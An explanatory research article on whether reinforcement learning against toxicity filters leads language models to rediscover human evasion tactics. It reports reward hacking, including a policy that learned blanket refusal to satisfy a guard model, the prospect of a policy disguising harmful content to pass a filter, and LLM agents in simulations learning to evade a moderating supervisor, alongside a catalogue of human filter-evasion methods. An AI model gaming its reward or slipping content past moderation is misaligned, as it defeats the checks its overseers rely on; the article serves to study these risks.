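# Will reinforcement learning rediscover the evasion tactics humans use against content filters?

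## What are content filters, toxicity rewards and reward hacking?

A content filter is any automatic system that blocks, removes or demotes text it classifies as harmful. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and companies that run chatbots all use them, and people have long looked for wordings that get past them. Developers of language models also use filters in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. They base the reward on the filter's output, so that the model becomes less likely to write text the filter would flag. But harmful text that the filter misses earns the same reward as harmless text. A model trained this way can therefore learn to evade the filter too, which raises the question of how well the long record of human evasion predicts what the model will do.

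### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

The simplest filter is a word list. Software compares each word of a post with a list of banned words and blocks the post if any match. This takes little computation and anyone can inspect the list, but the filter misses every insult built from ordinary words, and it blocks a historian who quotes a banned word for good reason.

A toxicity classifier replaces the list with a statistical model. Developers have people label a large number of comments and train the model to predict the labels. The model then scores new text by how likely it is to be abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful. Much of the research on this subject uses Perspective API, a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. Jigsaw's page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable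 one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and it lists separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks. At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

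Perspective scores text from 0 to 1, and its users choose the threshold above which text counts as toxic. Researchers usually pick a value between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Toxic Bias* (2023), a study of how Perspective scores German. The comment software documented in the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* has a default of 0.8. Researchers also disagree about what the score means. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of sentence openings used to draw toxic continuations out of language models, treats the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues disagree because Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial mix of half toxic and half clean text, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such comments in a real forum are toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts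 sentences with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Unlike Perspective, which scores a snippet in isolation, a guard model can also use the rest of the conversation and a written safety policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one family of guard models, which the Qwen team trained on more than 1.19 million examples. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This is another choice of threshold, and it can change the results considerably. F1 is a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. For the largest Qwen3Guard model, switching from strict to loose raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on one set of test prompts and lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another, whose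 compilers defined harm more strictly.

### False negatives and false positives

A filter can pass harmful text, which is a false negative, or flag harmless text, which is a false positive. Raising the threshold for flagging text produces more false negatives and fewer false positives, and lowering it does the reverse, so an operator can't eliminate both kinds of error by adjusting the threshold.

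*Why So Toxic?* (2022) shows roughly how often Perspective erred at the time. The paper introduced a tool that triggers toxic replies from chatbots and uses Perspective to judge them. To check Perspective's judgments, three of the paper's authors labelled replies by hand. Its precision was 0.53, so only about half of the replies it flagged were toxic by their labels. Its recall was 0.64, so it missed 36% of the toxic replies. That 36% is the evasion rate, the share of truly toxic texts that a classifier marks as non-toxic, though nobody here was trying to evade the classifier.

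Errors like these cluster in certain kinds of text, so an evader could find changes of wording that reliably produce them. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. All five missed implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt without naming its target. They also wrongly flagged counterspeech (replies that argue against hate), slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, and ordinary content about minorities. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. According to documentation for the forum software Discourse, Perspective's standard model flags a friendly declaration of love with a swear word in it at the default setting.

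### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. In reinforcement learning researchers call the model under training the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs, and they call the model as it stood before training began the base model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the loop, which in its common form goes like this:

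1. Take a prompt and sample several replies from the policy.
2. Give each reply a score. When the score comes from a toxicity classifier or guard model, it is a toxicity reward.
3. Compare each score with the average for that prompt, then adjust the model's weights so that replies above the average become likelier and replies below it become less likely.
4. Charge the policy for drifting from the base model, and start again with a new prompt.

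Suppose a policy writes four replies to one prompt, the classifier gives them toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, and the reward is one minus the score. The rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, with an average of 0.7. Training makes the last reply much less likely and the first a little more likely. In symbols, each reply *y* to a prompt *x* contributes (R(*y*) − *b*) · ∇ log π(*y*|*x*) to the update, where R is the reward, *b* the average and π the policy. The update depends on the score but not on the reason for it, so the first reply is reinforced just as strongly whether it is polite or an insult worded in a way the classifier misses. The classifier's threshold has no effect when the reward is computed from the raw score, so a reply at 0.1 still gains on one at 0.2, even though both would pass any threshold a moderator would set.

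Step 4 is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single reply, the penalty is roughly a weight β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small β lets it change more to increase reward. Developers use the penalty because they check a reward's accuracy on text like the base model's, so they know less about that accuracy as the policy moves further from such text.

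The KL penalty can make a large difference. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained language models against a small learned reward model and used a larger, more robust one to stand in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.37 on this stand-in. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty they tried raised it slightly, to 16.81. Even so, some newer recipes drop the penalty for tasks such as mathematics, where a fixed rule checks the answer, because it slows training and may bring no gain. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that leaving it out risks reward hacking when a learned model supplies the reward. This warning applies to toxicity classifiers, which are learned models.

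### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring high on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the model earns it with behaviour that follows the scoring rules but defeats their purpose. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or gap in the training environment lets the model skip the task. Getting toxic text past a classifier belongs to the first group. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes reward hacking as a persistent failure in models that use tools, and cites outside evaluators who found it in leading reasoning models.

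The first formal definition came in 2022 from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, the one used in training, with the true reward, the one the designer cares about. Write J(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

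Reward hacking is possible when some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares about all three equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no two fixed choices of rooms produce such a reversal.

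The reversal returns, though, if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1 on the two-room proxy and a true reward of 1. One that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten earns 0.9 on the proxy and a true reward of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may randomise, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Language models randomise, and no toxicity classifier ranks every possible policy as a careful human reader would, so practically every toxicity reward is hackable under this definition.

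That is a weaker conclusion than it sounds, because the definition requires only that a bad swap exist somewhere, and training may never come near it. In the paper's own words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues consider the condition for an unhackable proxy too restrictive to be useful and start from the base model instead. Their proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base model's own outputs, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy ends up with less true reward than the base model had. Under this definition, a policy that stopped half of its abuse and disguised the other half would not count as hacking, since readers would still be better off than before. The informal sense works better for a catalogue of evasion tactics, provided that someone checks the policy with a held-out judge, meaning a classifier or human rater that played no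 part in the reward.

### The reward written out

Most of the rewards at issue fit one formula, for a prompt *x* and a reply *y*:

R(*x*, *y*) = M(*x*, *y*) − α · P(toxic) − β · KL

P(toxic) is the classifier's score for the text, though what that score means is uncertain, and α sets its weight. M is the message reward, which the policy earns by keeping given content, such as an answer to the question or, in some experiments, a toxic meaning. The last term is the KL penalty. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used about the simplest version, with no message reward and a toxicity reward of one minus the Perspective score. The average worst-case toxicity of GPT-2, an early language model, fell from 0.192 to 0.130. But Perspective both supplied the reward and measured the result, so the drop doesn't show whether the text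 became less toxic or Perspective misjudged it.

Changing the terms gives three training setups.

| Setup | What earns reward | Error worth exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Filter-only reward (M = 0) | Passing the filter | False negatives |
| Filter plus message reward | Passing the filter with the content intact | False negatives |
| Reward for toxicity (+α in place of −α) | Text the classifier calls toxic | False positives |

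The Qwen team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based only on a filter, Qwen3Guard. A reply earned 1 if the filter labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The team used other models as judges so that the filter used in training would not also grade the results. In the mode without visible reasoning, one judge rated 64.7% of replies safe before training and 100% after, while the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The policy had learned to pass the filter by refusing to answer, which doesn't require a blind spot in the filter.

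The second reward added a score for helpfulness and penalized refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and the same judge still rated 98.1% of replies safe. Helpfulness is a mild message reward, since the model loses reward by withholding an answer. If a prompt asks for something harmful, a reply that provides it in a form the guard model misses would now score well on both safety and helpfulness.

Testers reward toxicity in automated red teaming, the search for a model's failures before the public finds them. One policy writes prompts, the model being tested answers, and the policy earns reward when a classifier calls the answer toxic. The policy gains nothing from false negatives, but it can exploit false positives, which are harmless answers that the classifier flags anyway, such as friendly swearing or a plain mention of someone's identity. At a precision of 0.53, nearly half of the flagged answers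 are false positives. If the policy learns to produce these, the testers get a list of the classifier's errors instead of the model's failures.

### Two kinds of evader

The Coral Project's software warns commenters when a draft scores above the threshold and lets them reword it before posting. They may respell a word or hint at the point, but the content stays roughly fixed because they already have something to say, and readers must be able to follow the new wording.

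A policy starts without any such content. If the filter score is the only reward, a pleasantry, a refusal and a disguised insult with the same score earn the same reward, so toxic meaning survives training only if something else favors it. That could be a message reward, a prompt that invites abuse, or a KL penalty that ties the policy to a base model that often produces abuse. For a human evader, readers play the role of M, because a post that nobody understands has failed even if it passed the filter. A policy's reward doesn't depend on whether readers would understand its output unless a developer designs it to.

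## What do people do to get past moderation?

Most evasion tactics change a message but keep it understandable to its readers. Email spammers were using several of these tactics by 2005, and users of Instagram, TikTok, Facebook and Roblox have since used many of the same ones.

| Tactic | Mild example | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "dirrrty" for "dirty" | Word lists, and classifiers trained mostly on standard spelling |
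| Look-alike characters | "n@me" for "name" | The same filters, unless software first turns the symbols back into letters |
| Sound-alikes | "seggs" for "sex" | Filters that compare letters and ignore pronunciation |
| Abbreviations | "SA" for "sexual assault" | Word lists, because short forms have too many innocent meanings to ban |
| Emoji | An ear of corn for "porn" | Filters that discard symbols or take them literally |
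| Code words | "panini" for "pandemic" | Word lists, and classifiers that learned only the ordinary meaning |
| Language switching | Latin letters inside an Arabic word | Filters built for one language or script |
| Splitting | "numbe", then "r" in the next message | Filters that judge one message at a time |
| Added benign words | Everyday words appended to an advert | Classifiers that add up evidence from every word |
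| Insinuation | "She's very articulate, for someone from there" | Any filter that judges wording and misses what it implies |

### Why the tactics work

Altered spellings, look-alike characters and sound-alikes are surface disguise, which means that a reader can recover the original word. They get past a word list because the list blocks only the exact strings on it, and its owner has to think of every variant. In a conference talk reported in Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, gave the early example of a drug's name with spaces between the letters, which most people recognize but basic word-blocking software may not. A toxicity classifier can miss the same disguise because it learned from comments that mostly use standard spelling, so a rare spelling gives it little evidence either way.

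Abbreviations, emoji and code words are harder to ban because they have ordinary uses. An operator could block "SA" and "panini", but the filter would also remove posts about South Africa and sandwiches. TikTok users have written "cornucopia" for "homophobia", and researchers who searched the app for the term in 2022 had to exclude videos about real cornucopias. Insinuation is even harder to block because every word in the message can be harmless, as in the implicit hate speech that the services in *Lost in Moderation* missed.

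Adding benign words leaves the offending text alone and changes what surrounds it. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a paper from 2005, studied spammers who insert or append words typical of legitimate email. The attack is easiest to follow on a naive Bayes filter, a simple classifier that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For a message made of words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ it computes

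log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(*w*ᵢ | spam) / P(*w*ᵢ | legitimate)]

and, in the simplest version, calls the message spam if the total is above zero. Take logarithms to base 2 and suppose that a message scores 6, which means odds of 64 to 1 that it is spam. A word four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam contributes −2. Four such words bring the total to −2, or odds of 4 to 1 that the message is legitimate, and the sales pitch is still there in full.

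A word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail doesn't change a naive Bayes filter's score. This fits Lowd and Meek's finding, reported in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), that adding random or common words to spam was ineffective against such a filter. The spammer has to find words that the targeted filter associates with legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek therefore tested passive attacks, where the spammer has to guess those words, and active attacks, where the spammer can send test messages and see which get through.

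Some TikTok creators use a version of the same tactic by adding the words "fake body" to videos of people in revealing clothes. They believe this will keep the software from counting the video as nudity.

### Respellings in the wild

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) assembled the largest collection of surface disguises discussed here in *Perturbations in the Wild*. Their program, ANTHRO, extracted more than 600,000 respellings from 18.3 million texts, including tweets, Wikipedia and Reddit comments, news comments and sensitive search queries. They chose sources likely to contain offensive language.

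ANTHRO first gave every word a code for its sound. Le and colleagues built on the older Soundex system, which keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also handles look-alike characters, such as a zero used for the letter o. The program then compared words with the same code and kept those only a few edits apart, such as "dirty" and "dirrrty", which differ by two added letters.

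Le and colleagues also checked whether people really write such variants. They generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words with ANTHRO and with TextBugger, an earlier program that follows fixed rules such as swapping neighboring letters, then searched for them in 34 million news comments. The comments contained 7.1% of TextBugger's variants and 55.7% of ANTHRO's. ANTHRO had an advantage because its variants came from human writers, some of them news commenters. Still, the low figure for TextBugger suggests that rules invented by researchers are a poor guide to what people do.

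The figure of 600,000 includes more than evasions. ANTHRO finds words that look and sound alike, and it can't distinguish a writer who is dodging a filter from one who mistyped, stretched a word for emphasis or wrote "republikan" as a jibe. It counts different capitalizations as separate entries, and much of what it collected isn't abusive. It also misses emoji and most code words, which needn't sound like the words they replace.

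The timing of a ban gives better evidence of intent. Instagram stopped returning results for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million posts from pro-eating-disorder communities, dated between 2011 and 2014. The paper is named after one of the new tags, a respelling of "thigh gap". *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes another user-made tag, #proanaa, which adds a letter to #proana. Both respellings get past a search block that matches exact strings, and members can still recognize them.

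Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts under the respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community did. Georgia Tech also says in the headline that banning words makes things worse. The comparison alone can't establish that, because the users in most distress may have been the most likely to switch to the new spellings.

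Some users later gave up tags altogether. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* describes people who avoid hashtags and other textual clues that would link their posts to the subject. A researcher who collects posts by tag would miss these posts, and so would a filter that checks only text.

### How users learn what gets through

In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada about algospeak, wording that users adopt to avoid automated moderation. They found the creators by compiling 70 known algospeak terms, searching TikTok for videos that used them and writing to 198 of the videos' creators. Because everyone they interviewed already used algospeak, the interviews can't show how common it is.

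The creators didn't know which words TikTok restricted, so they guessed from the videos they had lost, the published guidelines and what other creators seemed to avoid. One lost a video about sexual assault after writing out the word "harassment", but found that similar videos stayed up when the word was partly masked. Another reported posting a video on LGBTQ+ issues eleven times, using a lot of algospeak, before TikTok showed it to a wide audience. Most creators began by swapping single words. When a substitute seemed to stop working, they tried emoji, gestures or whispering. Some found that an invented word such as "unalive" kept working longer than a familiar word with symbols in it.

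The platform also recognized some of the substitutes. When the researchers searched for the 70 terms, three returned no videos, only reminders of the guidelines or a helpline number. It is less certain how well the others worked. One creator put the success rate of algospeak at 90% for social commentary, but creators see only that a video disappeared or drew few views, and low views can have many causes. Nobody posted matched videos with and without algospeak to measure the difference.

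Users of Roblox, a game platform popular with children, get quicker and clearer feedback because its filter replaces blocked words in chat with hash marks. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and used text recognition to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%. To study evasion, they read 12,612 messages from 94 users who each had at least seven masked messages.

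Splitting a message over several lines was the most common tactic in this group. Users also respelled words, replaced letters with symbols, wrote digits out as words and used shortened forms of insults. Some tested the filter deliberately. After it masked the name of a chat app, one user tried an abbreviation and then described how the name began and ended. The user learned something about what the filter blocked from each attempt, much as a spammer does in an active attack. This trial and error is closer to reinforcement learning than the TikTok creators' guesswork is, though masked words give coarser feedback than a classifier's raw score.

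Kaushik and Hasan chose users the filter had already caught, and they stopped reading when new cases added no new tactics. Their list shows the range of tactics persistent users try, but not how common those tactics are across Roblox. They also recorded the chat after filtering, so failed disguises appear in their data only as rows of hash marks.

Once one person has found a tactic, others can copy it without knowing how the filter works. Modern Arabic uses dots to distinguish letters that otherwise look the same, but an early form of the script had none. In May 2021, when Israeli efforts to displace Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah neighborhood of Jerusalem set off a wave of posts, Egyptian and other Arab users began to write without the dots to get past moderation. Al-Monitor (2021) reported that websites would convert ordinary text to the dotless form for them.

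Undotted script had got past hate speech filters on Instagram, according to internal Facebook documents described in Arab News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*. Such evidence from inside a platform is unusual. A Gaza reporter in the same article had less success with other tactics. He avoided sensitive words and put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names, but he was still starting over for the 17th time.

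Hosny and Nasef (2025), in *Lexical algorithmic resistance*, scraped Facebook to find which tactics and keywords Arabic-speaking users used to post in support of Palestinians. They followed the practice from the Sheikh Jarrah evictions into the war that began in October 2023 and found that the keywords and their variants differed by region. Their summary, *What Happens When Your Voice Is Algorithmically Silenced?* (2025), mentions words broken into syllables and the undotted script. *Arabic users trick algorithms to keep Palestinian content online* (Mashkoor) describes other users mixing Arabic and English letters. A scrape can collect only posts that are still online when it runs, so it shows which tactics people used but gives little evidence of how often those tactics failed.

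### Evading rules that may not exist

People often disguise words that filters may not block. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measured this in 200,913 Chinese-language videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. This genre is useful for studying disguised words because its narrators constantly mention killings, police and drugs, and usually say the original word aloud while the caption disguises it.

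Zhao extracted the captions with text-recognition software, had the language model GPT-4o propose disguised terms, and checked the proposals by hand. The resulting dictionary has 2,067 terms, all of which replace Chinese characters with Latin letters. In one caption, for example, an L replaces the second character of the word for "elf". Zhao left out emoji, code words and skipped words because they are harder to detect reliably, so the totals are a lower bound.

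About 80% of the channels disguised words, but only 15% of the videos contained a disguised one. Even words about killing, the topic with the highest rate, were disguised just 5.5% of the time. Words such as "first" and "most" were disguised only 1.8% of the time, but they are so common that they accounted for 10,082 disguises, the third-largest total of any topic. These words are inoffensive in a film summary, but China's advertising law forbids sellers to make absolute claims about their goods, and creators appear to have applied that rule to videos that aren't advertisements.

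Chinese creators can also use commercial tools that flag risky words before they post. Zhao restored the original words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran it through two of these tools. Creators had disguised 171 words in the sample, and at least one tool flagged 61 of them (35.7%). The two tools also produced 947 and 3,116 flags on words that creators had not disguised. Creators and toolmakers therefore agree only partly on which words are risky, and the guesses of either group may not match what Douyin removes. Liang Li, a Douyin vice president, said that the word restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that it was a rumor that creators needed to use one popular substitute for "money".

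Creators disguised words less often in videos with a sponsor's advertisement, by 1.26 percentage points overall, although Zhao had expected the opposite because these creators have more to lose. However, they disguised superlatives more often, at 3.0% in videos with advertisements against 2.2% in videos that the same channels posted on the same day without one. For words about poison and drugs, the rate was 2.6% with advertisements and 5.4% without. Only 498 videos had advertisements, so the figures for single topics are uncertain, but they are consistent with creators taking more care over a published rule when it clearly applies to them.

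Zhao concludes that beliefs about moderation influence algospeak more than moderation itself does. The evidence supports this but doesn't settle it, because outsiders can't inspect Douyin's filter and the company has reasons to understate how much it restricts. The dictionary has almost no disguised references to topics on which the rules are certainly strict, such as Xi Jinping and LGBTQ subjects. Zhao suspects that creators avoid those topics completely.

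Counts of human evasion thus include many disguises that nobody needed. They also miss much of the evasion that succeeded, because researchers usually search for forms they already know. The TikTok interviewers took their 70 terms from news articles and social media posts, so the terms were already public. Kaushik and Hasan used a language model to find unsafe Roblox conversations that the platform had let through, but in a hand-labeled test the model found only 71% of the unsafe conversations. For a comparison with trained policies, the human record is therefore more useful as a list of what people try than as a measure of what works.

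### Who uses these tactics

Some of the people who disguise their words mean harm. On Roblox, Kaushik and Hasan found respellings and split messages in insults, sexual remarks and requests for other players' phone numbers. The TikTok creators used similar substitutions to talk about sex education, autism, racism and gay life. Most of them believed the software ignored context, and several believed it was biased against groups they belonged to. The researchers in the TikTok study had excluded videos with graphic violence, crime or extremism when looking for interviewees, so the sample leans toward harmless uses and can't show what share of algospeak is harmless.

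Larger surveys suggest that the fear of wrongful removal is widespread. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 TikTok users in the United Kingdom and found that users from marginalized groups often felt that TikTok censored posts that broke none of its rules. The paper also cites an earlier survey of several platforms, in which Black and trans users reported losing posts about their own lives that followed the rules. Conservative users in that survey also reported many removals, but typically of posts that did break rules on hate speech or misinformation. All of this is self-reported, but the *Lost in Moderation* audit found the same kind of errors when it tested moderation services directly.

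Some users also adopt algospeak because they believe that platforms are censoring them for political reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) found this among users in North Africa when it studied moderation of the region's Arabic dialects through interviews, focus groups and online surveys.

A disguised word is weak evidence that a post is harmful. One TikTok creator started writing "le$bean" after the platform took down comedy videos on LGBTQ+ subjects. A filter that treated every such spelling as abuse would take those videos down again.

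## How far can a message be disguised and still be understood?

A person who disguises a word still needs readers to recognize it. This limits every tactic in the catalogue above, since a heavier disguise may get a post past the filter but also keep its intended readers from understanding it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe the trade-off with two curves, one for detection and one for understanding, and test it on language models.

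The psychologist Herbert Clark distinguished addressees, whom a speaker wants to reach, from bystanders, who happen to be listening. In algospeak, the readers are the addressees and the filter is a bystander. Algospeak has to hide its meaning from a machine while remaining clear to as many people as possible, whereas encryption usually hides a message from other people and lets machines process it.

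### Two falling curves

Let *d* be the amount of disguise, roughly the number of altered words in a sentence. U(*d*) is the share of readers who recover the meaning, and D(*d*) is the probability that the filter flags the text. Fillies and colleagues propose that both fall along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as they approach zero. For understanding, the curve is

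U(*d*) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(*d* − β)))

where α sets how steep the fall is and β is the amount of disguise at which half of the readers still understand. Readers who share more background with the writer can cope with more disguise, so their β is higher. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) gives a similar account of visually altered words, whose legibility depends on the context, the likeness to the original, the position of the changes and what the reader already knows.

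Fillies and colleagues call the threshold for understanding "Majority Understandable Modulation". For each text, they take the smallest *d* at which fewer than half of the readers infer the meaning, then average over texts. They also use the term for the point where detection falls to half, so "understanding threshold" and "detection threshold" are clearer names.

In this model, an evader wants the amount of disguise *d* that maximizes U(*d*) · (1 − D(*d*)), the chance that a message passes the filter and a reader understands it. Algospeak works well if adding disguise lowers detection before it lowers understanding. If understanding falls first, no amount of disguise works well.

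### The experiment with 700 altered sentences

To test the model, the team wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, such as a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the six words in each sentence that contributed most to its classification as misinformation. A researcher then disguised each sentence at five levels, altering from about 10% to about 50% of its words in order of importance. The researcher did this with seven strategies, which produced 700 items.

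Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, served as both filter and reader. As filters, they judged three times whether a sentence contained misinformation, and the majority verdict counted. As readers, they tried to reconstruct the altered words, and an answer had to be at least 95% similar to the original to count as correct. The thresholds for GPT-4o-mini, in levels of disguise, were as follows.

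| Strategy | Detection falls to half | Recovery falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.71 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 4.43 | 0.76 |
| Emoji | 3.78 | 1.46 |
| Abbreviations | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| Respelling as another known word | 4.18 | 4.59 |
| Sound-alikes | 5.20 (beyond the tested range) | Not reached |
| Respelling as an unknown word | Not reached | Not reached |

Each level adds roughly one code word, so it took about 2.7 code words to get half of the statements past GPT-4o-mini, but less than one to halve its recovery of the original words. An appendix table lists the detection threshold as 3.70, which would widen the gap. In all seven models, recovery failed with fewer code words (0.5 to 1.2) than detection did (1.7 to 3.7).

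An evader needs a message to pass the filter and still be understood, and code words rarely achieve both. With one code word, GPT-4o-mini reconstructed the original in 40% of cases, but the fitted detection curve implies that it still flagged about 93% of the statements. Multiplying 40% by the 7% that passed gives a success rate of about 3%. With three code words, about 60% of statements would pass, but the model could recover almost none of the replaced words.

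Altered spellings had the opposite problem. GPT-4o-mini could usually reconstruct them, but at the heaviest level it still flagged more than 80% of the statements with unknown-word respellings. Fillies and colleagues point out that substitutions such as "@" for "a" are too widely known to give a language model much difficulty. Most of the models also handled sound-alikes such as "Kovit" for "Covid", which are close to ordinary spelling mistakes.

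GPT-4o-mini also kept flagging sentences with emoji well after it had stopped recovering the words behind them, which the two-curve model doesn't predict. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a model can flag an odd pattern without working out what it means. The unaltered half of the sentence may also have revealed the topic.

These figures describe only language models, since no human readers took part. The code words were also unfamiliar, whereas many TikTok viewers already know that "panini" means the pandemic and don't have to infer it. The threshold of 0.85 is therefore better evidence about new code words than about established slang. The experiment tested only misinformation in English, so it is uncertain whether the same thresholds would hold for insults.

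### What human readers recover

People can understand a post without recovering every altered word. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) describes an experiment on 608 posts that the Chinese microblogging site had censored. Software replaced the sensitive keywords with homophones, which sound the same but use different characters, and three native speakers read each post. For 605 of the posts, most readers reported no difficulty with the content, but only 30% of the readings recovered all the original keywords, and 60% recovered at least half.

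Most of those readings would have failed a test that required every word. But the figure of 605 is probably too high, because it relies on readers' own reports and the instructions had told them to expect homophones. Real understanding presumably lies between the two measures, so the experiment by Fillies and colleagues may understate how readable heavily disguised messages are.

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues also reposted both versions of each post on Weibo. Among the posts that the site removed within two days, the disguised ones lasted 3.9 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. But Weibo censored about the same share of each version by the end of the two days. It employed many human censors alongside its keyword filter, and a disguise that ordinary readers can decode gives little protection against a censor who reads the same language.

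Chinese is also a counterexample to the finding that models catch most sound-alikes. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applied eight kinds of disguise to toxic sentences and had four native speakers rate their readability. Homophones scored 4.2 out of 5, yet they cut GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 85.5% to 44.2% when the instructions were in Chinese. Switching to traditional characters was slightly more readable, at 4.5, but detection rose to 94.2%. The team discarded sentences that scored below 3, so the averages somewhat overstate readability. The result probably differs from English because "Kovit" keeps most of the letters of "Covid", while a Chinese homophone can replace a character with one that looks different and has its own meaning.

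*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap between people and filters. Human readers recognized its visual disguises more than 86% of the time, while the moderation systems tested caught fewer than 1%. The trade-off between evading a filter and being understood is therefore severe when the filter and the reader process text alike, as they must when one language model serves as both, but it can almost disappear when readers use cues that the filter ignores.

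### Simulated users and a simulated moderator

Two simulations show how language models communicate when they have to get past a filter and still be understood. The first, *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024), had agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 pass information to each other in conversation. A supervisor, made up of a keyword filter and GPT-3.5, checked every turn. In the two-agent scenarios, the supervisor stopped the conversation when it found a violation and gave its reason.

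Before the next round, the agents were prompted to infer the supervisor's rules from past violations and write themselves better advice. If a conversation reached the end, an interview tested what each agent had understood, and the agents revised a second set of advice about making the message understood.

In one scenario, each agent had to convey a number between 1 and 100 without talking about numbers. An agent with the number 58 wrote about a seesaw poised in mid-air, which hints at the middle of the range. Its partner had 32 and wrote about the precipice of a mountain, which hides the number well but gives a reader few clues. Over the experiment, the agents guessed 58 more accurately than 32.

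The second scenario was an illegal pet sale. One buyer asked for a parrot by describing a "canvas" with vibrant colors that could produce melodious tunes. GPT-4 agents consistently evaded the supervisor after about 10 rounds, and GPT-3.5 agents after about 25. Even so, the agents often conveyed only the seller's time and place and the people involved. The fourth fact, the animal, was lost most often, and it also most needed a disguise because the supervisor was looking for it.

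A third scenario asked four agents to argue on a forum about the release of treated water after a nuclear disaster. GPT-4 agents needed 27 attempts to post ten replies in the first round, and an average of 11.68 after ten rounds of revision. In one post, an agent praised skilled navigators who chart a course through unfamiliar waters. A reader probably could not tell from this which side the agent was on. Cai and colleagues found that both models had substantial room to improve at conveying their positions.

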